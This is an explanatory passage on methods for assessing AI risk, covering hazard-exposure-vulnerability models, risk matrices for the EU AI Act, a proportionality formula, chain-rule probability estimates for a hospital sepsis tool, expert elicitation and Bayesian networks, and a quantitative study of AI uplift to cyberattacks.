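Zanotti and colleagues analyse AI risk using only hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and show that systems can be risky for different reasons. When a system detects skin cancer, selects military targets or advises a court, the hazard is the main concern, because someone could lose their life or freedom through a single error. A recommender system, which chooses the videos or products that people see online, does little damage with any single suggestion, but exposure is high because it influences practically every user of a large platform. Social robots that keep older people company or help teach autistic children mostly make harmless mistakes, such as misreading an emotion, and each robot interacts with few people. But those people are unusually vulnerable, so even small mistakes deserve attention.

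The three determinants also suggest different remedies. A government can reduce the hazard by keeping language models out of medical diagnosis, or reduce exposure by letting only a few people use a new system at first. It can reduce vulnerability by protecting users, as spam filters do against fraudulent emails.

Zanotti and colleagues argue that small trials can miss risks that appear only when a large part of society uses a system. In a trial with 500 users, a chatbot might give slightly slanted political answers and nobody might mind. The same slant could matter in an election if half the voters used the chatbot. A larger trial would be more informative, but it would also put more people at risk.

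General-purpose systems are even harder to assess. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, argue that an analyst who cannot foresee a misuse also cannot say who would suffer from it or how vulnerable those people are. Novelli and colleagues think that scenarios are the only way to avoid treating all general-purpose systems alike. Both views can be right, because an analyst can assess a language model's use in one court much as they would assess any other tool, but even many such assessments would leave out the uses that nobody has thought of.

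### When people adapt to the system

A geologist can estimate the hazard from a volcano without knowing how many people live nearby, because their presence doesn't affect whether it erupts. Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response are harder to separate for an AI system, because people change their behaviour once it is in use. Judges with a risk-scoring tool may stop reading the files, which leaves defendants more vulnerable to the tool's mistakes. Nurses might likewise stop looking for sepsis if a system does it for them. Lawyers may learn which answers lower a client's score. A defendant whom the judge detains by mistake cannot show that he would have stayed out of trouble, so the developer won't find that mistake in the court records used to train the next version.

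Climate researchers also have to account for how people adapt to risk. Simpson and colleagues describe Caribbean fishers who catch fewer fish in open water and turn to the shallows, where some fishing methods damage coral reefs. The reefs absorb most of the energy of incoming waves, so the fishers' response to one risk leaves their villages more exposed to hurricanes.

Adaptation therefore doesn't rule out using the model for AI, but each assessment needs a date. A court could assess the tool before installing it and again six months later, when it can check how often judges depart from the score. If they almost never do, human oversight is a weaker response than it appeared on paper.

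### Counting a safeguard twice

Novelli and colleagues list missing control bodies and procedures among the drivers of vulnerability, but they list human oversight as a response. Suppose a court has no panel to review high scores. An analyst could count this gap twice, once as high vulnerability and again as a weak response. A method that adds or multiplies the two ratings would then overstate the court's risk.

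Researchers also disagree about how to classify safeguards. Zanotti and colleagues put shelters and evacuation plans under vulnerability. They note that some risk analysts recognise a fourth component, the capacity to cope with a disaster, but usually treat it as part of vulnerability. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report depicts responses as modifying hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The IPCC's approach fits court C, whose rule prevents the tool from affecting the defendants' freedom.

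The simplest way to avoid double counting is to enter each safeguard in the causal chain at the step where it acts. The review panel then appears once, as a barrier between the score and the detention. Vulnerability can then refer only to people's own circumstances, such as poverty or illness. Listing the responses separately, as Simpson and colleagues do, still helps because somebody has to decide on them and pay for them.

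### Can a right be exposed?

An analyst can measure the exposure of houses on a flood plain by counting them and estimating their value. Exposure is harder to measure for the right to a defence, because the right has no location or price and everybody has it. The climate model partly allows for this, since Reisinger and colleagues explain that risk also applies to cultural and spiritual values. For the court's tool, the analyst can count the defendants whose right is at stake each year, which is more informative than writing "right to a defence" under exposure.

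But a right can be damaged even when the final harm is avoided. A house is unharmed if the flood stops at the doorstep, while a defendant who cannot find out why he got a high risk score has lost part of his defence even if the judge releases him an hour later. An analyst who counts only detentions would miss this loss, so it needs a separate causal chain that ends with the hearing.

A more serious problem is how Novelli and colleagues weigh exposure. They balance the values that the tool threatens against those it is meant to serve, such as safety and efficiency. A tool with large benefits could then appear to put less at stake, even if it led to just as many wrongful detentions. Reisinger and colleagues reserve "risk" for adverse consequences and ask authors to describe benefits separately, whereas Simpson and colleagues let risk include both good and bad outcomes. Keeping harms and benefits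 separate seems better for risk scenarios. Officials deciding whether to buy the tool need to see each before weighing them, especially as defendants bear most of the harm and other people get most of the benefit.

### Where the list of interactions stops

Sixteen drivers, four for each determinant, make 120 possible pairs and 560 possible groups of three. Extrinsic risks would add more, and nobody could investigate them all. Simpson and colleagues advise analysts to choose one of their three levels of detail, and they accept that many assessments will start simple and grow as knowledge improves. Choosing a level limits the work, but analysts still need a way to decide which interactions to include. The case studies illustrate the framework but don't test whether including more interactions leads to better estimates.

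One practical rule is to keep an interaction only if it could change somebody's decision. The outdated records and hidden reasons meet this rule because the court can fix either one. A cascade from a wrong score to lawsuits, falling investment and a weaker European AI industry gives the court nothing to act on. It may still matter to a legislator, who would need evidence for each step, as with any other causal chain.

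Novelli and colleagues concede that their method might complicate the AI Act's procedures and, in the short run, deter companies from deploying or investing in AI. To reduce the burden, they suggest naming the key drivers for each field in EU rules so that courts need not identify them from scratch, automating part of the work, and starting with a few organisations, perhaps those with less risky systems. They expect the method to save money in the long run because fewer systems would face stricter rules than they need and safeguards would work better.

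The shared list of drivers is the most useful of these suggestions because it would also let regulators compare one court's assessment with another's. However, a busy court may not consider drivers missing from the list, even if the police have just merged two databases and half the records are wrong. The promised savings are harder to judge because Novelli and colleagues give no figures for what an assessment would cost or how many systems would move to lighter rules. Starting with a few organisations would provide some of these figures.

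## Can scenarios be ranked with scales and matrices?

A court with five scenarios about its risk-scoring tool, or a hospital with three about its sepsis tool, will want to know which to deal with first. A common aid is the **risk matrix**, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The analyst finds the column and row that fit a scenario and reads a rating, such as "high", from the cell where they meet. Matrices are attractive when data are scarce because they don't require analysts to estimate an exact probability.

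### A matrix for the AI Act

Novelli and colleagues use a matrix to sort scenarios into the four risk categories of the draft AI Act. The draft banned systems with unacceptable risk and required documentation and conformity checks for high-risk ones. It imposed only a general duty of transparency on limited-risk systems and encouraged voluntary codes of conduct for minimal-risk ones.

| Severity | Likelihood 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
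|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Limited | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Serious | Minimal | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Moderate | Minimal | Limited | High | High | High |
| Light | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | High | High |
| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | Limited |

Suppose a fault in the court's tool could send dozens of innocent people to prison for years, which most people would call a major harm. The matrix rates the risk as limited whether the chance of this is 1 in 6 or 1 in a million, although the first scenario is more than 160,000 times as likely as the second.

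Dividing likelihood into five equal bands puts most of the AI scenarios that worry people in the first column of the matrix, because their probabilities are well below 20%. The British risk register avoids this problem by making its lowest bands much narrower, with three of the five below 5%.

The matrix also doesn't specify what the likelihood refers to. In court B from the last section, the tool led to the wrongful detention of 35 out of 1,000 defendants. If wrongful detention counts as a serious harm, its likelihood for any one defendant is 0.035, so the risk is minimal and the tool could be left almost unrestricted. But the court is practically certain to wrongly detain at least one person during the year, and if the likelihood refers to that, the risk is unacceptable and the tool could be banned.

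Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that someone else might fill in the cells differently, for example by rating a moderate harm with a likelihood between 0.2 and 0.4 as high. Better cells would help, but the analyst would still need to state whose risk the likelihood describes and over what period.

### The weight formula

In a second stage, Novelli and colleagues test whether the category from the matrix is proportionate. They adapt a formula that the legal theorist Robert Alexy developed for conflicts between constitutional principles:

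$$W = \frac{I \times W_x}{C \times W_y}$$

For the tool that predicts reoffending, $x$ is public safety, which the tool is meant to serve, and $y$ is the principle that courts punish people only for what they are guilty of. $I$ is how much the legal category interferes with public safety by restricting the tool. $C$ is how important it is to protect $y$ in this scenario. $W_x$ and $W_y$ are the weights of the two principles in the abstract.

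Each score is 1, 2, 4 or 16. The score for interference depends on the category: 1 for minimal risk, 2 for limited, 4 for high and 16 for unacceptable. Novelli and colleagues set the interference at 16 and the other three scores at 4:

$$W = \frac{16 \times 4}{4 \times 4} = 4$$

They treat any result from 1 to 4 as proportionate, so the ban passes.

#### Why 1 to 4?

Novelli and colleagues say only that this range is reasonable given the numbers they use. The lower limit makes some sense, since a result below 1 means the restriction sacrifices less than it protects, and the law could perhaps be stricter. The upper limit reflects a British safety principle, under which companies must keep reducing a risk until the further sacrifice would be "grossly disproportionate" to the gain. This allows the sacrifice to exceed the gain, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be four times the gain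 rather than three or ten.

The choice matters because the reoffending case sits exactly on the limit. Moving one score by a single step on the scale can change the verdict:

| Change | Result | Proportionate? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Yes |
| Weight of safety rises from 4 to 16 | 16 | No |
| Weight of safety falls from 4 to 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Importance of the guilt principle rises from 4 to 16 | 1 | Yes |
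| Importance of the guilt principle falls from 4 to 2 | 8 | No |
| Interference falls from 16 to 4 | 1 | Yes |

Changing the abstract weight of the guilt principle has the same effect as changing its importance. Altogether, three of the seven possible one-step changes would make the ban disproportionate. Two lawyers who agree on almost everything could easily differ by one step.

In the last row of the table, an interference score of 4 belongs to the high-risk category, so both banning the tool and allowing it under strict rules are acceptable under the formula. The score can't be used to choose between them. Alexy's separate test of necessity might settle the question, because it favours the less intrusive of two equally suitable measures.

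#### Do the scores follow the scale?

The worked examples don't always follow the paper's scale. In the reoffending case, Novelli and colleagues attribute the interference score of 16 to the high-risk category, which should score 4 on that scale. They also describe the interference as affecting legal certainty, although the principle they are weighing is safety.

Two shorter examples use a score of 8, which is not on the scale. One of them is $(16 \times 4)/(8 \times 2) = 4$, again just inside the range. Replacing the score of 8 with 4, the next permitted score down, raises the result to 8, which is disproportionate. Replacing it with 16, the next one up, lowers the result to 2, which is inside the range. The preprint and the published article contain the same figures.

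These slips are easy to correct, but measuring safety and guilt in the same units is harder to justify. Novelli and colleagues concede that nobody can fix the values of fundamental rights in advance, and say they use numbers for clarity. For simplicity, they also leave out Alexy's variable for how reliable the premises are, so a guess counts as much as a measurement. Dividing the answers to the four questions behind the formula adds little, but the questions are still useful because a legislator who answers them has to name the principle the law would sacrifice.

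### The general case against matrices

The best-known critique of risk matrices is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. He showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than one in ten. Many of the other pairs are ties, like the two major harms above.

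A matrix can also reverse the order of two risks. Suppose one fault in the court's tool has a likelihood of 0.19 and would keep a defendant in detention for 100 days, which the analyst rates as serious. Another has a likelihood of 0.61 and would keep a defendant in detention for 10 days, which the analyst rates as light. On average, the first leads to 19 days in detention and the second to about 6, yet the matrix rates the first risk as minimal and the second as high.

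Cox found that risk matrices do worst when the more severe risks are also the less likely ones, and can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. This is a serious problem for AI risk analysis, since analysts usually think the worst outcomes are the least likely.

The cut-offs also make similar risks look very different. A serious harm is rated a minimal risk at a likelihood of 0.19 but a high risk at 0.21, and few people could tell these likelihoods apart. A company could even lower its rating by splitting a scenario. A serious harm with a likelihood of 0.3 is a high risk, but if the company writes it up as two separate chains with a likelihood of 0.15 each, both are rated minimal, although the defendants are in just as much danger.

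Even a correct rating isn't enough to decide how to spend money, because two scenarios may both be rated high when fixing one takes a new computer system and fixing the other takes a clearer letter.

The best argument for matrices is that they help people organise a discussion when they have no numbers. A nurse might rate the ignored-alert chain as likely and serious, while the software company rates it as unlikely and minor. With both ratings on the matrix, they can see that they disagree about likelihood and severity, and ask each other why. The nurse may know how often her colleagues close alerts without visiting the patient, which the company has never measured.

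Using a matrix in this way is consistent with Cox's advice to be cautious and to explain carefully the judgments behind it. The harm comes when somebody later copies only the cell's colour into a report, so that the next reader never learns what the nurse knew. A matrix like the one above is too crude for a legal category that determines whether a company may sell a product.

### Wide bands of odds

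Wisakanto and colleagues keep the matrix but change its scales. Each likelihood band covers a factor of ten. The bands run from "1 in 10 or more" down to between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, with a bottom level for things that are practically impossible. They prefer bands to single probabilities because an exact figure for an unprecedented event would suggest more precision than anyone has.

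Severity has six levels, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. The same levels also cover damage in dollars, lost jobs and harm to the environment, among other things. Each combination of likelihood and severity has a risk level from 0 to 9.

These scales work much better for the earlier example. For a harm that kills at least 700 people, a likelihood of 1 in 6 gives a risk level of 7, while one in a million gives a level of 2. The assessor also has to state the period the estimate covers, such as one year or five.

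Very different scenarios can still get the same level. A 10% chance of 700 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of 500 million deaths both get level 7, although their average death tolls are 70 and 500. Many people would worry about the second even more than these averages suggest. The tool therefore also counts the scenarios in each cell and records the reasons for each estimate, so that readers can see what each level is based on.

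Wisakanto and colleagues list familiar events to help assessors choose a band, but they put some events in the wrong band. Flipping seven heads in a row has a probability of 1 in 128, yet it illustrates the band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. The entries for two poker hands, four of a kind and a straight flush, appear to be swapped. The scale also has no band for probabilities between 1 in a trillion and 1 in 100 million. The tool was an early version that users had only begun to test, and these mistakes are easy to fix. But assessors will probably misplace AI scenarios more often, because the probabilities of those scenarios can't be calculated exactly, as card odds can.

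When assessors in a team disagree widely, they review each other's reasoning and choose the highest reasonable estimate. This guards against understating a risk, but it also moves contested scenarios up the ranking, so one scenario could rank above another mainly because its assessors disagreed more.

#### Three factors

For estimating likelihood, Murray and colleagues report that Wisakanto and colleagues suggest multiplying three probabilities:

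$$P(\text{scenario}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". In the example of the criminal group that uses an AI model to write convincing emails to a power company's staff, the capability exists, so the first factor is 1. If the chance that a group tries this against the company in a given year is 0.2, and the chance that an attempt causes a blackout is 0.002, the product of the three factors is 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. This falls in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

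The formula is quick to apply, and it keeps assessors from treating a dangerous capability as if it were already a disaster. But the last factor has to cover every step from an employee opening the email to the backup systems failing. Murray and colleagues instead estimate a probability for each step.

Multiplying bands also increases the uncertainty. If an assessor multiplies three estimates, each known only to within a factor of ten, the result can vary by a factor of a thousand, which is three bands. Two scenarios one band apart may then be in the wrong order.

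The formula also works only for misuse. In the missed-case chain at the hospital, nobody misuses the sepsis tool, and the patient dies because the tool lacks a capability her doctors expected it to have. Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to look for such failures as well as dangerous abilities, so they would need a different formula for about half of what they ask assessors to look for.

### Comparing two chains directly

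An analyst can also put two chains side by side and ask which has better evidence. The hospital could compare the ignored alert with the falsified record:

| Question | Ignored alert | Falsified record |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone observed the first event? | Nurses can say whether they close alerts unread | The hospital knows of no case |
| Has anyone measured a condition the chain needs? | Yes, most alerts are false | No |
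| Does someone have to intend harm? | No | Yes |
| What must fail afterwards? | Later checks on the patient | Login security, then later checks on the patient |

The evidence for the ignored alert is stronger in every row, so the hospital can reasonably investigate it first. The comparison takes an hour, needs no scale, and produces a record that a critic can dispute row by row.

However, strong evidence doesn't make a chain likely. Hospitals keep good records of alerts but may have poor records of tampering, since a successful intruder hides the changes, so falsified records might be more common than anyone knows. The table can only show which chain the hospital currently has more reason to believe.

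Comparisons become harder when the evidence conflicts or when several people vote. Suppose a nurse ranks the ignored alert first, the missed case second and the falsified record third. A doctor ranks them missed case, falsified record, ignored alert, and a security officer ranks them falsified record, ignored alert, missed case. The ignored alert then beats the missed case, the missed case beats the falsified record, and the falsified record beats the ignored alert, each by two votes to one. Voting gives no winner, so the three have to go back to the reasons for their rankings.

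The number of pairs also grows quickly. Three chains need three comparisons, but the 95 risks in the British register would need 4,465. Pairwise comparison is best for a short list, or for the few scenarios at the top of a long one.

### What a ranking without numbers can support

A ranking without numbers is good enough for deciding what to look into first, or for choosing between fixes that cost about the same. The order is even certain when one chain requires everything another does plus one more event, because the chain with the extra event can't be more likely.

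A ranking doesn't show how far apart the scenarios are. The first might be slightly worse than the second or a thousand times worse, and a hospital that can afford only one expensive remedy needs to know which. Ranks also can't be added up, so a ranking doesn't show whether ten scenarios near the bottom would together do more damage than the one at the top.

A ranking also can't show whether a scenario is acceptable, because some scenario will always rank first, however safe the system is. Murray and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. An aircraft maker could rank an aircraft's possible failures correctly and still not know whether the aircraft met this limit.

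Jackson and colleagues see the same gap in research on catastrophic AI risk, where scenarios have become more sophisticated but there are few methods for comparing their importance. Officials therefore struggle to use the scenarios to set limits or choose between safeguards. Describing risks in words also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. If an analyst predicts that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, almost any later figure is consistent with the prediction. Murray and colleagues point out that anyone can check a predicted tenfold rise in damages against later losses.

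## Can probabilities be put on the steps of a scenario?

To find out whether one chain is twice or a thousand times as bad as another, the hospital has to put a probability on each step and multiply them. Few of these probabilities come from data. The rest are experts' guesses, and researchers disagree about how useful that makes the result.

### The chain rule

The probability of a whole chain is the probability of its first step, multiplied by the probability of each later step given that all the earlier ones have happened. For a chain of $n$ steps:

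$$P(s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_n) = P(s_1) \times P(s_2 \mid s_1) \times \cdots \times P(s_n \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{n-1})$$

An analyst can easily forget to estimate each step's probability given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the hospital's records show that nurses close 30% of alerts without visiting the patient. That figure covers all alerts, most of which are false. For the ignored-alert chain, the hospital needs to know how often nurses close an alert without a visit when the patient is developing sepsis. That rate is probably lower than 30%, because some of these patients look ill.

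Murray and colleagues combine the probability of the chain with two other quantities:

$$\text{risk} = \text{frequency of initiation} \times P(\text{chain completes}) \times \text{harm}$$

The frequency is how often the initiating event happens in a year. Suppose nurses close 20 correct alerts a year, a quarter of those patients go unnoticed until morning, and each then waits eight extra hours for antibiotics. The risk is $20 \times 0.25 \times 8 = 40$ hours of delay a year. This is an average, so it has the weakness Kaplan and Garrick saw in multiplying probability by consequence.

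### The three sepsis chains in numbers

The table gives a low and a high figure for each step. A few come from Wong and colleagues' two studies of Epic's tool. The others are made up, only to show how the calculation works.

| Chain | Step, given the steps before it | Low | High | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed case | Transplant patients admitted in a year | 300 | 300 | Invented |
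| | The patient gets sepsis | 0.07 | 0.15 | Low: share of all stays with sepsis in the 2021 study. High: invented |
| | The score stays below the threshold | 0.4 | 0.6 | Low: a threshold that catches 60% of cases, as in the 2026 study. High: invented |
| | Nurse and doctor both notice too late | 0.03 | 0.18 | Invented |
| Ignored alert | Alerts in a year | 3,000 | 3,000 | Invented |
| | The alert is correct | 1 in 35 | 1 in 21 | The 2026 study |
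| | The nurse closes it without a visit | 0.05 | 0.3 | Invented |
| | Nobody finds the patient before morning | 0.2 | 0.5 | Invented |
| Falsified record | Logins with a stolen password in a year | 0.05 | 0.5 | Invented |
| | The intruder changes temperatures and heart rates | 0.001 | 0.05 | Invented |
| | One of the affected patients has sepsis | 0.1 | 0.3 | Invented |
| | Staff trust the record and treat the patient late | 0.2 | 0.6 | Invented |

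Multiplying all the low figures in a chain, and then all the high ones, gives a range for the number of late treatments. The last column is based on delays of eight hours for the ignored alert and five hours for the other two chains. These delays are also invented.

| Chain | Late treatments a year | Hours of delay a year |
|---|---|---|
| Missed case | 0.25 to 4.9 | 1.3 to 24 |
| Ignored alert | 0.86 to 21 | 6.9 to 171 |
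| Falsified record | 0.000001 to 0.0045 | 0.000005 to 0.023 |

The top of the range for the falsified record is 4,500 times the bottom. Even so, on these figures the hospital can rank this chain last. Even if the intruder delayed treatment for ten patients with sepsis instead of one, the top of the range would be about 0.2 hours a year, still below the lowest figure for the missed case.

The other two ranges overlap, so the hospital can't tell which chain is worse. But it can tell that it needs to find out how often nurses close a correct alert without a visit, because the high figure for that step is six times the low one. Comparing alerts with patients' charts for a month would probably narrow that range.

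These figures describe the risk with the tool in use, not the uplift. A man whose nurse ignores a correct alert may be no worse off than in a hospital without the tool, where he would have had no alert. To find the uplift, the hospital would need a second calculation for the same patients with only the nurses' regular checks.

### Baseline and indicators

In SaferAI's method, Murray and colleagues estimate every factor twice, first for attackers who get no real help from AI and then for attackers who do. They also split the frequency of attacks into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year. AI could affect these separately, by leading new people to try and by letting experienced criminals work faster.

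The baseline comes from past attack rates, case studies and incident reports. The comparison works less well for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because those scenarios have no version without AI to compare against.

For the second calculation, the analyst needs evidence of what the AI system can do, which Murray and colleagues call a key risk indicator. It could be an incident report, an attempt by testers to make the system misbehave, or an uplift study, in which people try a task with and without AI help. Murray and colleagues mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because these are cheap and work for both new and old systems.

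In one method, researchers arrange the tasks in a benchmark by difficulty and pick about five, from easy to hard. They then ask experts to imagine an AI system that reliably solves tasks up to the difficulty of one of these and mostly fails at anything harder. The experts estimate how likely criminals with this system would be to succeed at a given step. Once they have done this for each selected task, the analyst can use a new AI system's test results to read off a probability without consulting the experts again.

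This saves a lot of work later, but it assumes that an AI system that solves the test task is also likely to be useful to a criminal. The experts have to make that inference themselves.

### Asking the experts

Expert elicitation means getting estimates from experts through a fixed procedure, to reduce the effects of overconfidence and of people who dominate the discussion. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first studies the question and answers it alone. The group then meets to discuss the answers and the reasoning, with experienced forecasters asking questions. Afterwards the experts answer again in private, and the analyst combines these second answers.

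For each question, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The three values form a three-point estimate. Asking for confidence separately lets the expert give a range without working out a "90% interval".

The procedure is slow. A scenario can have ten factors with five difficulty levels each, so an expert has to answer 50 questions twice. Murray and colleagues found that this took up to a month of part-time work. To save time, they skip steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI, because AI can improve those steps only a little.

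### From guesses to a distribution

A best guess isn't enough to calculate with, because an expert usually names the most likely value, which can be well below the average. To estimate a quantity such as the number of attacks, Murray and colleagues use a curve called the PERT distribution. If $a$ is its lowest value, $m$ the most likely and $b$ the highest, its mean is

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

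Suppose an expert thinks a criminal group would make at least 2 attempts a year, most likely 5, and at most 20. The mean is $(2 + 20 + 20)/6 = 7$, so using the best guess of 5 would leave out more than a quarter of the expected attempts. If the expert is only 80% confident in the range, the curve has to extend beyond it at both ends. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use a beta distribution, a flexible curve that never goes below 0 or above 1.

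The next step is Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value for each factor from its curve, multiplies the values, and records the product. Repeating this thousands of times shows which products are common and which are rare.

The ignored alert shows why this is better than multiplying the ends of the ranges, which gives 0.86 to 21 late treatments a year. Reaching 21 would require every step to be at its highest figure at once. Suppose the hospital is 90% confident in each range and assumes that the values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If it draws a value for each step independently, 90% of the results fall between about 1.5 and 12 late treatments. Part of this narrowing depends on the assumptions. Lewis and colleagues criticized the *Reactor Safety Study* for choosing a logarithmic scale without evidence, and the same criticism would be fair here.

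When several experts have given estimates, the computer picks one expert at random for each repetition and uses only that person's estimates for the whole chain. This avoids combining one expert's optimistic estimate for the first step with another's pessimistic estimate for the second, which might describe a world that neither believes in. If the experts disagree strongly, the results can form two separate peaks, showing a disagreement that a single average would hide.

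The spread of the results reflects how unsure the experts are about the average year, but not how much worse a terrible year could be than an ordinary one. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that leaving this out probably understates the risk when a few rare attacks cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling such extremes separately.

### What the cyber study found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The attackers range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to states stealing secrets, and the harm is the expected yearly financial loss. The team took the steps from a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and linked them to two benchmarks of 40 tasks each, one of hacking puzzles and the other of real software flaws.

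The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts to make estimates, and nine accepted. They worked on only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company, in which criminals lock the company's files and demand money. For all nine scenarios, the team also used a language model that answered as five imaginary experts. One human expert checked the model's estimates for anything implausible.

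In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than in the baseline. The increase was largest for amateur email fraud. The estimates were higher still with an AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. AI raised the number of attackers in some scenarios and the chance of success or the damage in others. It did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

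These results are less solid than "seven of nine" sounds, because all but the ransomware scenario depend on the language model. For example, the risk fell in two scenarios, both involving difficult attacks, one on large companies and one by a state. The model's explanation was that AI tools might mislead such skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But its ranges were also much narrower than the baseline's, and this alone can lower the average. Suppose the baseline is 1, 2 and 30 attacks (lowest, most likely and highest), which gives a PERT mean of 6.5. If the new estimate is 1, 3 and 6, the mean drops to about 3.2, so the calculated risk halves even though the most likely number of attacks has risen by half.

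The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as how many criminals would attempt an attack. Their disagreement grew as the AI system they had to imagine became more capable. Their probability estimates varied less, perhaps only because a probability can't exceed 1.

Some experts were also poor at judging their own uncertainty. An expert whose answers are far from everyone else's has reason to give a wider range, so the team measured the correlation between how far an expert's answers were from the others' and how wide a range the expert gave. It averaged 0.38 but ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One person gave the same estimate for every difficulty level. Another put a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without considering the baseline.

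Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They published the figures so that other experts could say which ones they disagree with. That is a good reason to publish them, and expert feedback is more pressing now that the "current" AI systems in the study are a year old.

### Asking for the total instead

In a 2025 study of AI and biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute directly asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI systems could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and fell back to 0.4% if governments and AI companies also adopted certain safeguards.

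The institute's figures can be compared with SaferAI's baseline and uplift, and the institute's second figure is five times its first. Asking experts for the total probability is quicker than asking about each step, and it lets them consider routes that no analyst has written down. But their answers don't show which step the AI system makes easier, so someone who thinks the median of 1.5% is too high has no estimate for a particular step to dispute.

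### Bayesian networks

A shortage of nurses makes it more likely both that someone ignores an alert and that nobody checks the patient later. The hospital's chains leave out this connection because they treat every night alike. A **Bayesian network** can include it. The network is a diagram in which each node is something uncertain, such as whether the ward is short of nurses, and each arrow runs from one node to another that depends on it. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

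Suppose the ward is short of nurses on 20% of nights.

| | Nurse ignores a correct alert | Later checks fail |
|---|---|---|
| Short of nurses | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Enough nurses | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Over all nights, nurses ignore 12% of correct alerts and later checks fail 20% of the time. Now the hospital learns that a nurse ignored a correct alert last night. The probability that the ward was short of nurses rises from 20% to

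$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{0.12} \approx 0.67$$

Learning that an earlier check failed makes a shared cause more likely. The probability that the later checks also failed therefore rises from 20% to about 43%, even though nobody has examined them or the cause. The chain rule requires this higher figure for the later checks. Using the average of 20% instead would make the whole chain look less than half as likely as it is.

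A network can also combine guesses with data. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating an expert's opinion as a certain number of observed cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. For example, if a doctor thinks nurses ignore 10% of correct alerts, and is fairly confident, that opinion might count as 2 ignored alerts out of 20. If the hospital then finds that nurses ignored 12 of the next 40, the new estimate is 14 out of 60, or 23%. As more data arrive, the doctor's opinion affects the estimate less.

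#### A network for setting limits

Jackson, Raman and colleagues propose using such networks to decide when the risk from an AI system is too high. They complain that AI developers' own limits use words like "meaningful" and "significant" without defining them, and mostly describe what a model can do without estimating the harm. In a network, the final node could be the level of risk, from low to intolerable. A developer could then see how close it was to the limit, and which change in AI abilities or defences would cause it to exceed that limit.

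Their example is phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. Some nodes describe how convincing an AI system's messages are, others describe how well email filters work, and the last describes whether an employee opens the message. The team found evidence for some of these nodes. In one experiment they cite, people clicked on 54% of messages written by an automated AI tool, about the same as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same research, a language model recognised 97% of phishing messages without any false alarms. An analyst who included only the first result would greatly overstate the danger to a company that used such a filter.

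The network is only an illustration, and the team concludes that there is still no standard way to turn test results into probabilities for the nodes. The team adds that even with good probabilities, people would have to decide what counts as intolerable, which is not a statistical question.

#### Loops and parameters

The arrows in an ordinary Bayesian network can't form a loop. This makes cyberattacks hard to model, because criminals improve their messages, companies improve their filters in response, and the criminals adapt again. An analyst can get around this by giving each month its own copy of the nodes, with arrows running, for example, from January's filters to February's messages. A year would then need twelve copies, and somebody would have to estimate how quickly each side reacts.

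The number of estimates also grows quickly as more nodes point to the same one. A yes-or-no node with two others pointing to it needs four probabilities, one for each combination of their values. With five it needs 32, and with ten it needs 1,024. No group of experts could carefully estimate that many probabilities for a single node.

SaferAI's team avoids most of this by drawing a much simpler network. Each step of an attack depends only on the step before it and on the benchmark score. This is enough to estimate how often an attack succeeds, but it doesn't allow reasoning backward from one step to another, as in the short-staffed ward example. The network also doesn't connect the separate parts of the risk equation, so it leaves out the fact that more criminals would presumably try an attack once it became easier.

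### Can anyone check the estimates?

The 22 experts at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* discussed both approaches. Their most basic worry was that there is nothing to test the estimates against, since the catastrophes have not happened and the models are meant to help prevent them.

Researchers can still test some of the parts. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing a model's estimates with the results of uplift studies before adding those results to the model. If experts think an AI system doubles a beginner's chance of completing one step, a trial with two groups of beginners can show whether it does. Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions of such results in advance, which would make a failed prediction harder to explain away.

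Some predictions concern events that other people already count. One of SaferAI's models predicts that ransomware groups will each carry out many more attacks once AI systems can solve every task in the benchmark of real software flaws. Security companies should be able to see an increase that large, so if they don't, something in the model is wrong. An increase would be harder to interpret, because AI systems, defences and criminals' habits all change at the same time.

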